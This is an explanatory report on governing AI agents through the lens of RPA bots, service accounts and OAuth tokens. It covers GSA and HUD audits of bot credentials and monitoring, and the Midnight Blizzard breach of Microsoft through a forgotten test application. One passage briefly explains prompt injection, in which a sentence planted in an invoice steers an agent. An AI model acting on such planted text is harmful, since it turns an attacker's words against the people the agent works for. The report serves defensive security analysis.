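# What robotic process automation and service accounts teach about governing AI agents

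## Software bots, service accounts, tokens and AI agents explained

Organisations routinely let software work inside their systems without a person operating it. For example, a backup program copies files at night, and a scripted "bot" moves figures from one screen to another. Each program must first be given a means of access, such as an account, a key or a token. These are usually called non-human identities, and large organisations have accumulated many of them, often without tracking who is responsible for each. AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses its own steps to follow an instruction in ordinary language, now get into the same systems by the same means. The question is how much of the long record of audits and breaches involving older programs applies to AI agents.

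People in the trade use "non-human identity" for a bot, for the account the bot logs in with and for the password to that account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, has proposed a narrower definition: a thing counts as an identity only if it can prove who it is and receive permissions, and a key or token doesn't count unless it belongs to such a thing. On that view, the program is the identity and the key is its credential. According to THE Journal's *Report Recommends Separate Governance Model for 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026), an owner is responsible for the identity, while rotation (replacing a credential so that the old one stops working) applies only to the credential. Below, "non-human identity" has its broad everyday sense of any account, key or token by which software identifies itself to a system.

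### One invoice, four ways in

Suppose a company receives its suppliers' invoices in a purchasing system and has to copy the supplier, invoice number and amount from each into its accounting system.

An employee does this by logging in to both with a username, a password and probably a code from her phone. What she does next depends on her training, the rules of the job and her good sense. If the amount on an invoice has changed from $4,000 to $40,000, she may well stop and call the supplier. The accounting system's log shows her name next to each entry.

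A robotic process automation (RPA) bot is a script that imitates a person's clicks and keystrokes to do tasks such as copying data from one screen to another. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *RPA Program Playbook* (2020), a US government guide, compares it to an Excel macro that works across a whole computer. The bot does only what its script specifies. It will enter $40,000 without checking whether the amount makes sense, and if someone moves a box on the screen, it will either stop or copy the wrong thing. It also makes mistakes quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA) handles property and purchasing for the US government, and an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), warned that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before the agency noticed.

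Whose login a bot uses depends on whether an employee is running it. An attended bot runs when an employee starts it, usually under her own login. This is easy to set up, but the log then shows her name whether she or the script made the entry. An unattended bot runs by itself on a schedule or trigger, such as new invoices arriving at two in the morning. It needs its own login because no employee is signed in.

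The Playbook's advice on arranging this shows how thoroughly office systems assume that every user is a person. Each bot was to have a name that nobody could mistake for a human's, with its human sponsor listed in the "supervisor" field. Because internal systems typically require a Social Security number, agencies could set aside a range of mock numbers for bots. On access, the Playbook argued that because no agency would let one employee enter, approve and pay an invoice, none should let a bot do so.

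An account like this, which belongs to a program rather than a person, is called a service account. Backup tools, databases and scheduled jobs had used service accounts for decades before RPA.

The third way doesn't use the screens. The company subscribes to an online invoice-processing service, which connects to the accounting system through its API, the interface a system offers to other programs. The service gets access with an integration token, which companies usually issue through the OAuth standard. An employee clicks "connect" in the invoice service. Her browser takes her to the accounting system's own login page, where she signs in as usual, including entering the code from her phone. A consent screen then lists the permissions the service is requesting, called scopes, such as reading supplier records and creating bills. If she agrees, the accounting system sends a one-time code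 back through her browser, and the service exchanges that code for two tokens.

The service attaches the access token to every request. This token typically expires within about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, in some systems until someone cancels it, and is used only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

The service never gets her password, and the scopes limit what it can do. But a token generally works for whoever holds it. A thief who copies the access token can use it until it expires, and one who also gets the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, though this often requires the service's own secret as well. OAuth also has a variant in which the application doesn't act for an individual employee. An administrator registers the application and approves its permissions once for the whole organisation, and the application then obtains tokens with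 its own secret or certificate. In both cases, the service's behaviour is determined by its code, which another company wrote and can change.

An AI agent starts from an instruction such as "enter this week's invoices and flag anything odd." It works out the steps as it goes, using whatever tools its developers have connected, and two runs on the same invoices may differ. It may catch the extra zero, as the employee would, and it can cope with a moved box that would have stopped the bot. But its steps depend on the model's training and on everything the agent reads along the way, as well as on the instruction. A sentence planted in an invoice can end up working as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

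The agent still logs in with existing kinds of credentials, which may be the employee's own session, the bot's service account or an OAuth token. *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems* (Vakulov, 2026) describes agents as acting on behalf of service accounts and often inheriting broad privileges. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, summarised in Aembit's *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), found agents running on borrowed or shared identities.

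An unneeded permission matters more for an agent than for a scripted bot. Suppose the invoice bot's account can also delete suppliers. The bot's script never does this, so the permission goes unused unless someone steals the login or rewrites the script. An agent with the same account could delete a supplier on any run. Anyone can read the script to find out what the bot will do, but the scope of the agent's credential is the closest they can get to a firm statement of what the agent can't do.

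### Why a second login factor does not stop a program

The code from the employee's phone is a second factor. It protects her account because a thief with her password would still need her phone. A program running unattended has no phone and nobody to approve a prompt, so administrators either exempt its account from the second-factor rule or have it log in by a method that doesn't prompt, such as a key sent with each request. With OAuth, a person passes the second factor once, before reaching the consent screen, and the tokens then work without another check, sometimes for months. A thief with a working secret or token therefore faces no second check. Attended bots are a partial exception because a person has to log in before they can run.

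Other controls can substitute for a second factor. An administrator can restrict a service account's logins to known network addresses, or keep its key in hardware that prevents copying. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice, as summarised by THE Journal, emphasises tokens that expire quickly and work only for a particular recipient, so a stolen one is of little use. An organisation has to plan these controls separately for each program, but it can often turn on the second factor for all its staff with one policy.

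### The life of a credential

Whatever its form, a credential passes through six stages, or ought to.

1. Issue. Someone creates the credential and, ideally, writes down what it is for and who answers for it. The Playbook's writers wanted a human sponsor for every bot. For an AI agent the Cloud Security Alliance wants two people, a sponsor and an oversight owner.
2. Scoping. The issuer decides what the credential permits. The rule here is least privilege: an account gets only the access its task needs. The invoice service has to create bills, and it has no business approving payments.
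3. Use. The program stores the secret and presents it at each login, and careless storage leaks secrets. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, reports that 43% of the exposed secrets found by Entro Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, were outside code, in places such as build logs, project management tools and Slack.
4. Monitoring. Someone compares what the credential does with what it should be doing. That takes attribution, the ability to tell from the records which person or program took an action, and on whose behalf. The usual alarms for staff, such as a login at an odd hour, mean little for a program that runs round the clock. Agents make attribution harder still, because one agent can call another partway through a task.
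5. Rotation. A new credential replaces the old one, which stops working. This is routine on paper and nerve-racking in practice, because any program that still has the old credential breaks. Hence the alliance's advice to check that every dependent system has the replacement before retiring the original.
6. Removal. The task ends and someone cancels the credential. If nobody does, it becomes an orphaned credential, one that still works although its purpose has ended or nobody is responsible for it.

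None of this is new. The Playbook quoted an existing rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, that agencies must have ways to "bind, update, revoke, and destroy credentials" for automated technologies. The rule, in memorandum M-19-17, named both RPA tools and AI. Each agency had to work out how to comply.

When an employee leaves, the personnel department records the departure, which usually prompts someone to close the employee's accounts. A program comes into use when a developer deploys something or an administrator clicks "connect". It has no personnel record, and no departure date to prompt anyone to remove its access. That is why processes driven by human resources "do not naturally apply" to programs, as the Cloud Security Alliance puts it.

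When an employee leaves, the programs she set up can keep their access. The company closes her login, but the service account she created for the invoice bot stays open. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Layoff Aftershock No One Talks About* lists API keys, automation tokens and passwords in code among the things departing developers leave in place. Whoever finds the account a year later has little reason to switch it off, because that might stop the invoices, while leaving it on causes no visible problem. Some systems do cancel OAuth tokens along with the account of the employee who approved them. That breaks the integration, so administrators tend to approve the next one from an account that isn't tied to an employee.

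Cabra reports that 7.5% of the machine identities in Entro's data on cloud environments were between five and ten years old. Median job tenure was 3.9 years, so a fair number have probably outlasted their creators' time in the job. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, placed improper offboarding first on its 2025 list for non-human identities, according to Resilient Cyber. AI agents seem likely to have the same problem because they too can keep their access after a task is over. In a survey released through Business Wire, nearly half of organisations were extending their access models for people to cover agents.

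### How the bots spread, and how many identities there are

RPA spread through the US government from 2018, and the government documented its own adoption in some detail. Mulvaney (2018), then OMB's director, told federal agencies to cut pointless administrative work in memorandum M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work*. The GSA auditors later described this as a recommendation to use RPA, which slightly overstates it. The instructions to agencies list RPA as one example, alongside shared services and eliminating unnecessary reports, although Mulvaney added that his own office planned to use RPA in purchasing.

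The General Services Administration started its RPA program that same year and set up the Community of Practice in 2019. By January 2020 the group had more than 750 members from over 50 agencies, but there were still few bots. Its survey suggested that roughly 25 federal organisations were running pilots or had a few automations in use, about 10 more had five or more, and another five had at least 20. By December 2022 the General Services Administration had 119 active bots and had retired another 24. The group's membership had passed 1,400 by August 2024.

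The Playbook's first piece of advice was to "Just Get Started" after some initial planning. It estimated that saving every civilian employee 20 hours a year would be worth about $3 billion. It also acknowledged that there was no authoritative federal guidance on credentials for bots, so agencies were adapting older rules. Federal auditors later examined how two agencies had done this. The Playbook rejected as a myth the idea that RPA would soon be out of date and agencies should wait for AI. It treated RPA as a stepping stone to AI.

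Bots are only a small share of non-human identities, and the widely quoted counts of those identities come from companies that sell products for managing them. CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) reported 45 machine identities for every human one, based on a survey of 1,750 security decision makers. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reported 82, based on 2,600 respondents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reported 109, based on a survey of 2,930 security leaders. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) reported the highest of the four ratios, 144 to 1, up from 92 to 1 a year earlier, based on an analysis of 27 million identities in working company systems.

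These figures don't make a reliable growth curve, because few survey respondents will have counted every key in their organisation and CyberArk's 2022 announcement gives no method for the ratio. (A footnote to a related figure, the number of digital identities per employee, says that respondents estimated it.) Two months before the 82 to 1 figure came out, CyberArk's *AI Surge Drives a 40-1 Ratio of Machine-to-Human Identities* (2025) gave a ratio of 40 to 1 "in some organizations", from an interview recorded in 2024. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the ratio depends a good deal on who is asked.

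Entro did count, but only in its own customers' systems, so its figures represent only companies that buy from Entro. It reports that non-human identities grew by 44% in the year and that the ratio of non-human identities to human users grew by 56%. Both can be true only if the number of human users fell by about 8% or something else changed, such as the mix of customers.

Counts of non-human identities also depend on the definition used. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024) counted API keys, OAuth tokens and secrets as identities, but the alliance's 2026 definition treats them as credentials. An invoice service with one account, two keys and a token would count as four identities under the 2024 approach and one under the 2026 definition. A ratio based on such counts could therefore shift fourfold with no change in the systems themselves.

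The ratios support little beyond the plausible claim that programs outnumber people in a large company. In CyberArk's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said that their organisation's definition of a "privileged user" covered only people. That figure deserves more trust than the ratios because a security manager would know the answer without counting.

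## Audits of software bots at two US agencies

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, can read an agency's records and question its staff, whereas a survey can only report what security managers think is happening in their systems. Two inspectors general have looked closely at how their agencies controlled RPA bots. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published an evaluation in February 2023, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), and the GSA OIG published a security audit in August 2024. Staff at both agencies had written reasonable rules for bots but did not follow many of them.

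### Monitoring rules that GSA did not carry out

GSA issued its first security policy for bots in March 2019, about a year after the program began. The auditors, who worked from October 2022 to March 2024, assessed the program against the March 2020 version of that policy, which contained three rules for monitoring running bots.

The first required managers to set up baseline monitoring that would alert them if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to. For example, they would get an alert if a bot that normally handles 200 invoices a night suddenly opened 20,000. The program never built the means to do this monitoring.

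Each bot also had one or more custodians, employees who ran it and had to check its activity logs for errors every week. Managers told the auditors that the custodians had never had access to the logs.

The last rule required a full annual review of each bot's security controls and activity before GSA approved the bot for further use. The program didn't complete these reviews either.

With none of this in place, GSA probably depended on someone noticing a bad result. That works when a bot stops or produces obvious nonsense, but much less well when it enters wrong figures that look plausible, or reads files it has no reason to open.

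The weekly log review existed only on paper, because no custodian ever had the access needed to do it. The policy said who had to review the logs and how often, so the owner of a system that bots logged in to could reasonably have concluded that somebody was checking every week. The auditors don't say whether nobody tried to do the review or somebody complained and still got no access.

### How managers removed the rules

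Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements weren't realistic and should never have been in it. The manager responsible for the security of the bot systems said they would remove or modify those requirements. On February 14, 2023, about four months after the audit began, GSA published a revised policy, approved by its chief information security officer. According to the auditors, the revision eliminated all three monitoring rules.

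The revised policy, GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), still has a section on annual reviews but requires less in it. Staff must review each bot's privacy paperwork every year, and each bot needs a fresh review when the approval for the whole bot platform expires. For unattended bots, the developer still writes down a baseline "where possible and practical", including how long the bot should run, how often, and how many files it reads and writes on average, but nobody has to compare the running bot with that baseline. The policy no longer requires a weekly log review. Its change record lists one purpose of the revision as clarifying documentation requirements "to align to current practices".

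Deleting rules like these can be defended, because a rule that nobody can follow gives readers false comfort. A policy without such a rule may be better than a strict one that staff ignore. GSA also told the auditors that the changes "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis".

The auditors objected mainly that GSA dropped requirements as they pointed out violations, without first working out what monitoring its bots needed. The auditors seem to have the stronger argument. If the weekly review was failing because custodians couldn't open the logs, GSA could have given them access.

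The loss of the weekly log review probably matters most for unattended bots. Under the revised policy, only attended bots have custodians. An employee who runs a bot at her desk may see it go wrong, but a bot that runs at two in the morning leaves only its logs, and the policy no longer assigns anyone to read them each week.

### Security plans that left out the bots

Every federal information system has a system security plan, a document that describes what the system connects to, who can access it and how the agency protects it. Staff use these plans to assess whether a system's protections are adequate. GSA's bot policy called for each plan to list all the bots that used the system and show what data they moved. A separate GSA access control policy called for plans to cover "non-person entity" accounts, GSA's term for the accounts its bots run under.

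The auditors picked 20 of the 119 active bots, found that they worked in 16 systems, and read the plans for those systems. Staff hadn't updated any of the plans as the bot policy required. Seven didn't mention bots, and ten didn't list and authorise the non-person accounts. If a security analyst had seen an unfamiliar account changing records overnight in one of those ten systems, she couldn't have learned from the plan that the account belonged to a bot, or that anyone had approved it.

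The auditors chose the 20 bots by judgement rather than at random, so they warn that the results can't be projected to all 21 GSA systems that bots used. This hardly affects the main finding, because at least 16 of the 21 systems had out-of-date plans.

GSA uses a risk questionnaire to sort its bots into "simple" and "complex" ones. According to GSA's change record, the March 2020 policy had already dropped the requirement to update plans for simple bots. The auditors don't say how many of their 20 bots were simple. If only simple bots used a system, its owner could argue that the bot policy required no update. That argument wouldn't excuse leaving non-person accounts out of ten of the plans, because the access control policy required plans to include them.

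The bot program's managers said they lacked the responsibility, resources and authority to make sure security plans were up to date, although the policy gave them that job. The work seems to have fallen between two groups. The owner of an accounting system, for example, keeps its security plan but may not know which bots log in, while the bot team has that information. Later in the audit, GSA's chief information security officer and the security manager for the bot systems agreed that the bot program should track the updates.

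Meanwhile, GSA had turned the requirement into a suggestion. In the revised policy, the appendix on security plans is headed "Suggested Actions" and lets system owners decide which updates are necessary, although its first item still reads that the plan "must include a listing of all Bots". In its reply to the audit, GSA promised to make the updates compulsory again.

### People who kept access to retired bots

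The auditors also found the reverse of the departed employee whose bot keeps running: at GSA, bots retired and people kept their access.

A bot's custodians and developers have access to the bot and to the systems and data it uses. They no longer need that access for the bot once GSA retires it. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots, and it failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of those custodians. Two custodians of a bot that handled Social Security numbers kept their access for more than four months, and seven custodians of another such bot kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors checked, and managers removed it promptly after the auditors told them.

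The program's director said that GSA also hadn't removed any of the 13 developers' access to the retired bots or the systems behind them, which held personal, financial and procurement-sensitive information. Some of the developers may still have needed those systems for bots that were running, but the auditors don't discuss this possibility.

The director explained that the team hadn't considered how to retire bots when it set up the program. The design therefore had no step for removing credentials. Managers had requested removals through informal channels and kept no proper record of the requests. The program couldn't produce proof that anyone had removed three custodians' access, and some of its removal documents didn't name the custodians.

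GSA disputed the 14-day standard, saying its policy requires staff only to notify account managers within 14 days that an account is no longer needed. GSA appears to be right about the wording, since the auditors themselves describe the rule as one about notification. But that explains only a short delay, not one of four or ten months, and GSA conceded that its practices for removing access needed improvement. During the audit, it introduced a process that allowed 30 days to remove custodians' access. The process didn't cover developers, and GSA hadn't written it into the bot policy.

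GSA also said it disables bots promptly once the business office tells it they are no longer needed, which would make leftover access to them less dangerous. The auditors give no figures for how quickly GSA closed the bots' own accounts. Their evidence is about people with access to retired bots and the systems behind them, and it doesn't show that the bots' accounts had become orphaned credentials.

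The auditors also don't report a breach. They describe systems and data at risk of exposure, but they don't report that anyone misused leftover access or that a bot damaged any records. This is only slightly reassuring, because the program wasn't doing the log reviews that might have found a problem.

### GSA's argument that the script limits the bot

GSA objected to the warning, in the audit's background section, that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records. It said its controls made it "technically impossible for a bot to erroneously delete thousands of records" before the agency had identified the problem, and that they prevent a bot from deleting or overwriting data "unless specifically programmed to do so".

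The auditors replied that they had taken the warning from *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which GSA itself had founded. The guide describes bots that process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, so one piece of flawed logic has a large effect. The auditors added that the warning was background, not an audit finding. They didn't test whether a GSA bot could delete records in bulk. On the substance, they said only that the rest of the audit showed room for stronger security.

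Part of GSA's argument is sound, because a script with no delete step won't delete anything in normal operation. GSA also had a serious process for checking scripts in advance, so when it approved a bot, it had good grounds for saying what the bot would do. Under the GSA policy, the project team films the bot at work with a spoken commentary and extracts its workflow, the sequence of steps in the script. A security officer reviews both. For a complex bot with its own account, the officer uses them to check and correct the account's permissions. If a later change affects the bot's approved security, the bot goes back for another review.

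But the guide described the risk of flawed logic, which can cause damage even when a bot does exactly what it was programmed to do. Suppose a developer writes a bot to overwrite outdated supplier addresses but gets the test for "outdated" wrong. The bot will overwrite thousands of good addresses. An advance review might catch the error. If it doesn't, GSA has to notice the damage quickly, and it had never built the baseline alerts that could have helped.

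The argument also applies only while the bot itself is using the access. The 13 developers and the custodians who were removed late had their own access to the systems, and no script limited what they did there. Anyone who stole one of their logins would have had the same freedom.

GSA's revised policy allows AI in a bot only by exception, with extra approval from the bot systems' security manager and the chief information security officer. It adds that the security plan and controls may also need to change. The policy doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a team can't film in advance every step an AI agent might take, so the agent would have to be limited in some other way, most obviously through its account's permissions.

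### HUD's list of bots

GSA at least knew how many bots it had. HUD's list was wrong about half of its bots.

HUD started its program in October 2018 and began using its first bot in February 2020. Responsibility for the program moved from the chief financial officer to the chief information officer in December 2020, and moved again within the chief information officer's office when the official in charge left in April 2022. Only two federal employees managed the bots, alongside other duties, and contractors did most of the development. HUD stopped funding the main contract in March 2022.

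That month the chief information officer's staff reported 14 bots in production, saving 13,644 hours of work a year. The HUD OIG evaluators asked the offices that were supposed to be using the bots and found seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours. The evaluators' list of individual bots explains the difference.

| Status according to the bots' users | Bots on HUD's list | Hours a year HUD claimed | Hours a year by the users' estimates |
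|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 9 (7 distinct bots) | 2,014 | 1,015 |
| Reported finished, not yet used | 3 | 11,300 | 0 (1,076 if put to use) |
| Abandoned without ever being used | 2 | 330 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13,644 | 1,015 |

About 85% of the claimed savings came from bots that weren't doing any work. One bot accounted for two-thirds of the total. HUD expected it to save 9,100 hours a year by summarising reports on unspent obligations for an audit, but developing it took about three years, and by then employees had processed the transactions by hand. Even for the bots in use, HUD claimed roughly twice the savings that their users estimated.

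The users' figures are also estimates, and nobody timed the work. But users are in a good position to know whether a bot is running. The chief information officer's staff had relied on forecasts made before the bots existed and hadn't checked them since.

HUD paid at least $489,885 in contractor fees for a bot to remind employees about overdue security training. The bot would have saved 100 hours a year, but HUD hadn't used it. The evaluators thought HUD's existing spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job.

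For security, the inaccurate list matters more than the wasted money. The chief information officer's staff didn't know that two offices had dropped their bots, or that another bot was doing real work in an environment meant only for development and testing. They could hardly have removed access granted for a bot if they didn't know the bot was gone. One employee received access to the bots' machines to test a bot and still had it more than two years after HUD abandoned the project. Another user kept access for almost a year without needing it.

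HUD's own guidelines for developers set out the principle of least privilege and explained "privilege creep", in which people gradually collect access they no longer need, but included no procedure for periodically reviewing and removing access. HUD's list of who could use the machines was also unreliable. It left out five users' write permissions, and during a demonstration the evaluators watched a user enter an environment that the list didn't assign to that user. The evaluators didn't test everyone's access, so there may be more unneeded accounts than the two they found.

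The evaluators also reviewed the paperwork for five recent bots, and all five lacked documents or approvals that HUD's policy required. Four were too new to need the policy's annual assessment, and the fifth was due for one but hadn't had it.

### Unreliable savings at GSA and the IRS

HUD OIG cited GSA as an example of what a federal bot program could achieve. GSA had reportedly built more than 100 bots that saved 430,000 hours a year, though the evaluators noted that they hadn't checked the figure. Nine months later, in November 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that GSA couldn't support an earlier claim of saving more than 240,000 hours a year. GSA hadn't asked the people who used its bots how much time the bots saved them. It also hadn't tracked each bot's cost, so it couldn't tell whether the program saved money.

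The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had run into similar trouble with its first bot, according to *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). From May 2019 the bot checked government websites to see whether a company was fit to receive a contract. The IRS expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. TIGTA compared the bot's usage records with 2,774 new contracts, found a clear match for 1,096, and estimated savings of 2,740 hours. The shortfall came from how the IRS introduced the bot rather than from a fault in the bot itself. The IRS had trained all 224 contracting staff to use it, but managers didn't make it compulsory because they feared that doing so would hurt morale.

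Fourteen months after that bot went into service, the IRS program still had no approved charter, management plan or operating model, so it had not settled who was responsible for what. TIGTA did conclude that staff had tested the bot properly before release. The audit examined efficiency and management and made no findings on the bot's access, so it offers little evidence about credentials. It does add to the evidence that agencies put bots to work before deciding how to govern them.

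### Searches that HUD could not trace to a person

HUD's most serious security weakness involved two failures that made each other worse.

The software that ran HUD's bots could collect a central log of what each one did, but HUD didn't use this feature. Under HUD's policy, staff were supposed to monitor the bots' execution logs, yet neither the responsible officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew that it wasn't storing them. GSA's custodians had no access to their logs, whereas HUD had no central log at all.

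The other failure involved an attended bot that searched a database. HUD's guidelines required such a bot to log in with the credentials of the employee running it, so that the database would record that employee's name. This bot logged in with a machine identity, so the database would attribute every employee's searches to the same machine.

An investigator who wanted to know which employee had looked up a record would then have to check the bot's own logs to see who was running it at the time, and HUD wasn't keeping central logs. The evaluators say that searches made this way wouldn't be readily identifiable with the employee, though they don't describe any failed attempt to trace one.

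The machine identity could also have given employees access they weren't supposed to have. Because the bot logged in as the machine, the database checked the machine's permissions rather than the employee's. If the machine could read records that an employee couldn't, she could see them by asking the bot. HUD said the bot predated its current guidelines and agreed that developers should avoid this arrangement, but it hadn't changed the bot by the time of the evaluation.

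If HUD's rule had been followed, the database would have recorded the employee's name but not the bot's, and a full record would have to name both. The same is true for any attended bot that runs under its user's login.

Shared accounts cause a related problem among unattended bots. GSA's *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce* (2021) warned other parts of government against giving bots group accounts with excessive privileges or failing to identify each bot uniquely. GSA's own policy from two years later only partly follows that advice. It gives unattended bots accounts separate from people's and keeps their passwords in a vault that changes them frequently. But several bots can share an account if they need the same permissions. Bots that need more than a standard user's permissions must each have their own account, unless the security manager approves an exception.

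This limits excess access, because no bot gains permissions just by sharing an account. It is less helpful for tracing changes to a particular bot. If an invoice bot and a supplier bot share an account and 300 supplier records change overnight, the account name won't show which bot changed them. Someone would need to check the logs of the platform that runs the bots.

### Which recommendations are still open

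GSA has dealt with the complaint about savings. Its inspector general had recommended that it measure the bots' performance and track the cost of developing each one. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 18, 2026) concluded after limited testing that GSA had taken appropriate action and needed to do nothing more.

The evaluation recommended making realistic plans for the program, capturing and monitoring central logs, reviewing access periodically, and having attended bots use the employee's own login. HUD's chief information officer didn't dispute the evaluation and promised to work on all four recommendations. An undated public listing for HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* shows all four as open.

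GSA agreed with all seven recommendations in the security audit but disputed parts of the finding. Its Office of Inspector General lists four of the recommendations as open. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) confirms that the same four were unfinished on March 31, 2026, and shows that GSA had moved their due date from July 31, 2025 to August 31, 2026.

The three recommendations that have left the list called mainly for new requirements and procedures: security plans must cover bots, system owners must consider whether their controls need updating, and GSA must have a process for removing access to retired bots. The four that remained open require GSA to reassess its monitoring, enforce the bot policy, and check the access and controls described in the security plan of every system that bots use.

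## Microsoft's forgotten test application

GSA's auditors found neglected access but didn't report a breach. At Microsoft, hackers used an old test application to read senior leaders' email. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard. This is its name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

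### From a guessed password to company email

The hackers got in through a test tenant. A tenant is an organisation's directory of users, applications and permissions in Microsoft's cloud. A company can have many tenants, and Microsoft had millions.

Microsoft published a technical explanation of the attack on 25 January. The hackers started in late November 2023 with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Here they tried only a small number of accounts, with few attempts, so that repeated failures wouldn't trigger a block. They also sent their traffic through internet addresses that ordinary users share. One account in the old test tenant had a password they could guess and no second factor.

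The hackers used that account to take over what Microsoft calls a "legacy test OAuth application", which had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment. They then created more OAuth applications, and a new user account to consent to them in the corporate environment. Finally, they used the old test application to give the new ones the full_access_as_app role, which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

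Microsoft removed the hackers' access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors. That was about seven weeks after the intrusion began.

Investigators traced the hackers in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read email. Searching for known bad internet addresses would have helped little because the hackers changed theirs so often. Microsoft advised customers to watch instead for signs such as an application suddenly making many more email requests. GSA's rule on baseline monitoring for bots was based on a similar idea, but the agency never put the rule into practice.

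### Why closing the first account would not have been enough

An application holds the mailbox role in its own right, so it can read people's email without any of them signing in.

If Microsoft had noticed the guessed password in December and closed the test account, the old application would still have had its corporate access, and hackers who had added their own secret to it could have kept using it. If Microsoft had deleted that application too, the new ones would have remained, with their own logins and the mailbox role. Microsoft had to find every application the hackers had created or altered, as well as the extra user account. Its technical write-up warns that attackers who misuse OAuth can keep their access to applications after losing the account they started from.

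### How a test application can have real power

Microsoft didn't explain how a test application got access to its corporate environment. Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, published a detailed reconstruction in *Microsoft Breach* (2024). He suggests that the application existed in both tenants.

An application is registered in its home tenant. When another tenant accepts the application, that tenant's directory gains an entry for it, called a service principal, which administrators there can give permissions. A secret added to the registration in the home tenant also lets the application log in to the other tenant. Robbins thinks the old application was registered in the test tenant and had a service principal with powerful permissions in the corporate tenant. If so, the hackers only had to add a secret in the test tenant, where security was weaker, to use those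 permissions in the corporate tenant.

Administrators could easily overlook this kind of arrangement. When Robbins wrote, Microsoft's web portal showed which applications had certain powerful permissions, but not the names of those permissions or the applications' home tenants. He told readers to find both in the raw data with their browser's developer tools.

Old applications also pile up. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Review and Clean Up Entra ID Enterprise Apps* (2021) reports that its author found 16 in his own tenant that he could remove immediately. They came from trials, abandoned experiments and old Microsoft pilots, and some had received their permissions as early as 2015.

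Microsoft's test application may have lingered in the same way, but Microsoft didn't disclose who owned it, when anyone had last used it for its proper purpose, or whether it still had one. The word "legacy" suggests neglect, and probably nobody was reviewing the application's permissions.

### What analysts infer about the application's permissions

Microsoft also didn't specify what "elevated access" meant, so Robbins inferred it from what the application did. Microsoft states that the hackers used the application to give the mailbox role to other applications. According to Robbins, an application can do this only if it has one of three top administrative roles or a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, which lets it grant permissions. (Another permission would let it first give itself one of those roles.) He thinks AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All is the most likely. He argues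 that with any of these, the hackers had complete control of Microsoft's corporate tenant.

The choice of permission is an educated guess. The inference about the level of power is much stronger because it is based on an action Microsoft reported. It doesn't show that the hackers used all of that power, and Microsoft's technical account describes only email collection.

If the old application was that powerful, it could have given itself the mailbox role, so it isn't obvious why the hackers created new applications. In comments published in The Stack's *How Russian spooks hacked Microsoft*, Robbins suggested that the new applications would help the hackers keep their access longer and draw less attention to the old one.

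It is less certain whether the account with the guessed password was itself an administrator's. HITB's *In major gaffe, hacked Microsoft test account was assigned admin privileges* reports a researcher's view that it was. Microsoft gave this some support in its first announcement, which said the hackers had used "the account's permissions" to reach the mailboxes. But in its technical explanation six days later, Microsoft attributed the elevated access to the application. Robbins lists several ways the account could have taken over the application, including administrative roles in the test tenant, but being listed as the application's owner could have been enough.

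### Who was affected

Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion on 19 January. It said the hackers had reached "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and had taken some emails and attachments. The hackers, known as Midnight Blizzard, were initially looking for information about themselves. Microsoft had no evidence at that point that the hackers had reached customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

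On 8 March Microsoft reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It had still found no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. But they were trying to use passwords and other secrets they had found in customers' emails to Microsoft. Some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, had increased as much as tenfold in February. In an amended notice to investors (*Form 8-K/A*), Microsoft warned that further unauthorised access might occur, though it reported no material effect on its operations.

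Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, apologised to Congress that June for this intrusion and an earlier Chinese one. Smith (2024) testified in *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* that the SVR's hackers used to withdraw once a victim discovered them, but were now putting in more resources and fighting for control.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs was one of the affected customers. Its officials told Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024, *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*) that the hackers had found a set of its credentials in the stolen emails. Around January, the hackers used them to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second, probably to check that the credentials worked. The department changed the credentials after Microsoft notified it in March. The US Agency for Global Media and the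 Peace Corps also confirmed that Microsoft had notified them. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the breach exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities.

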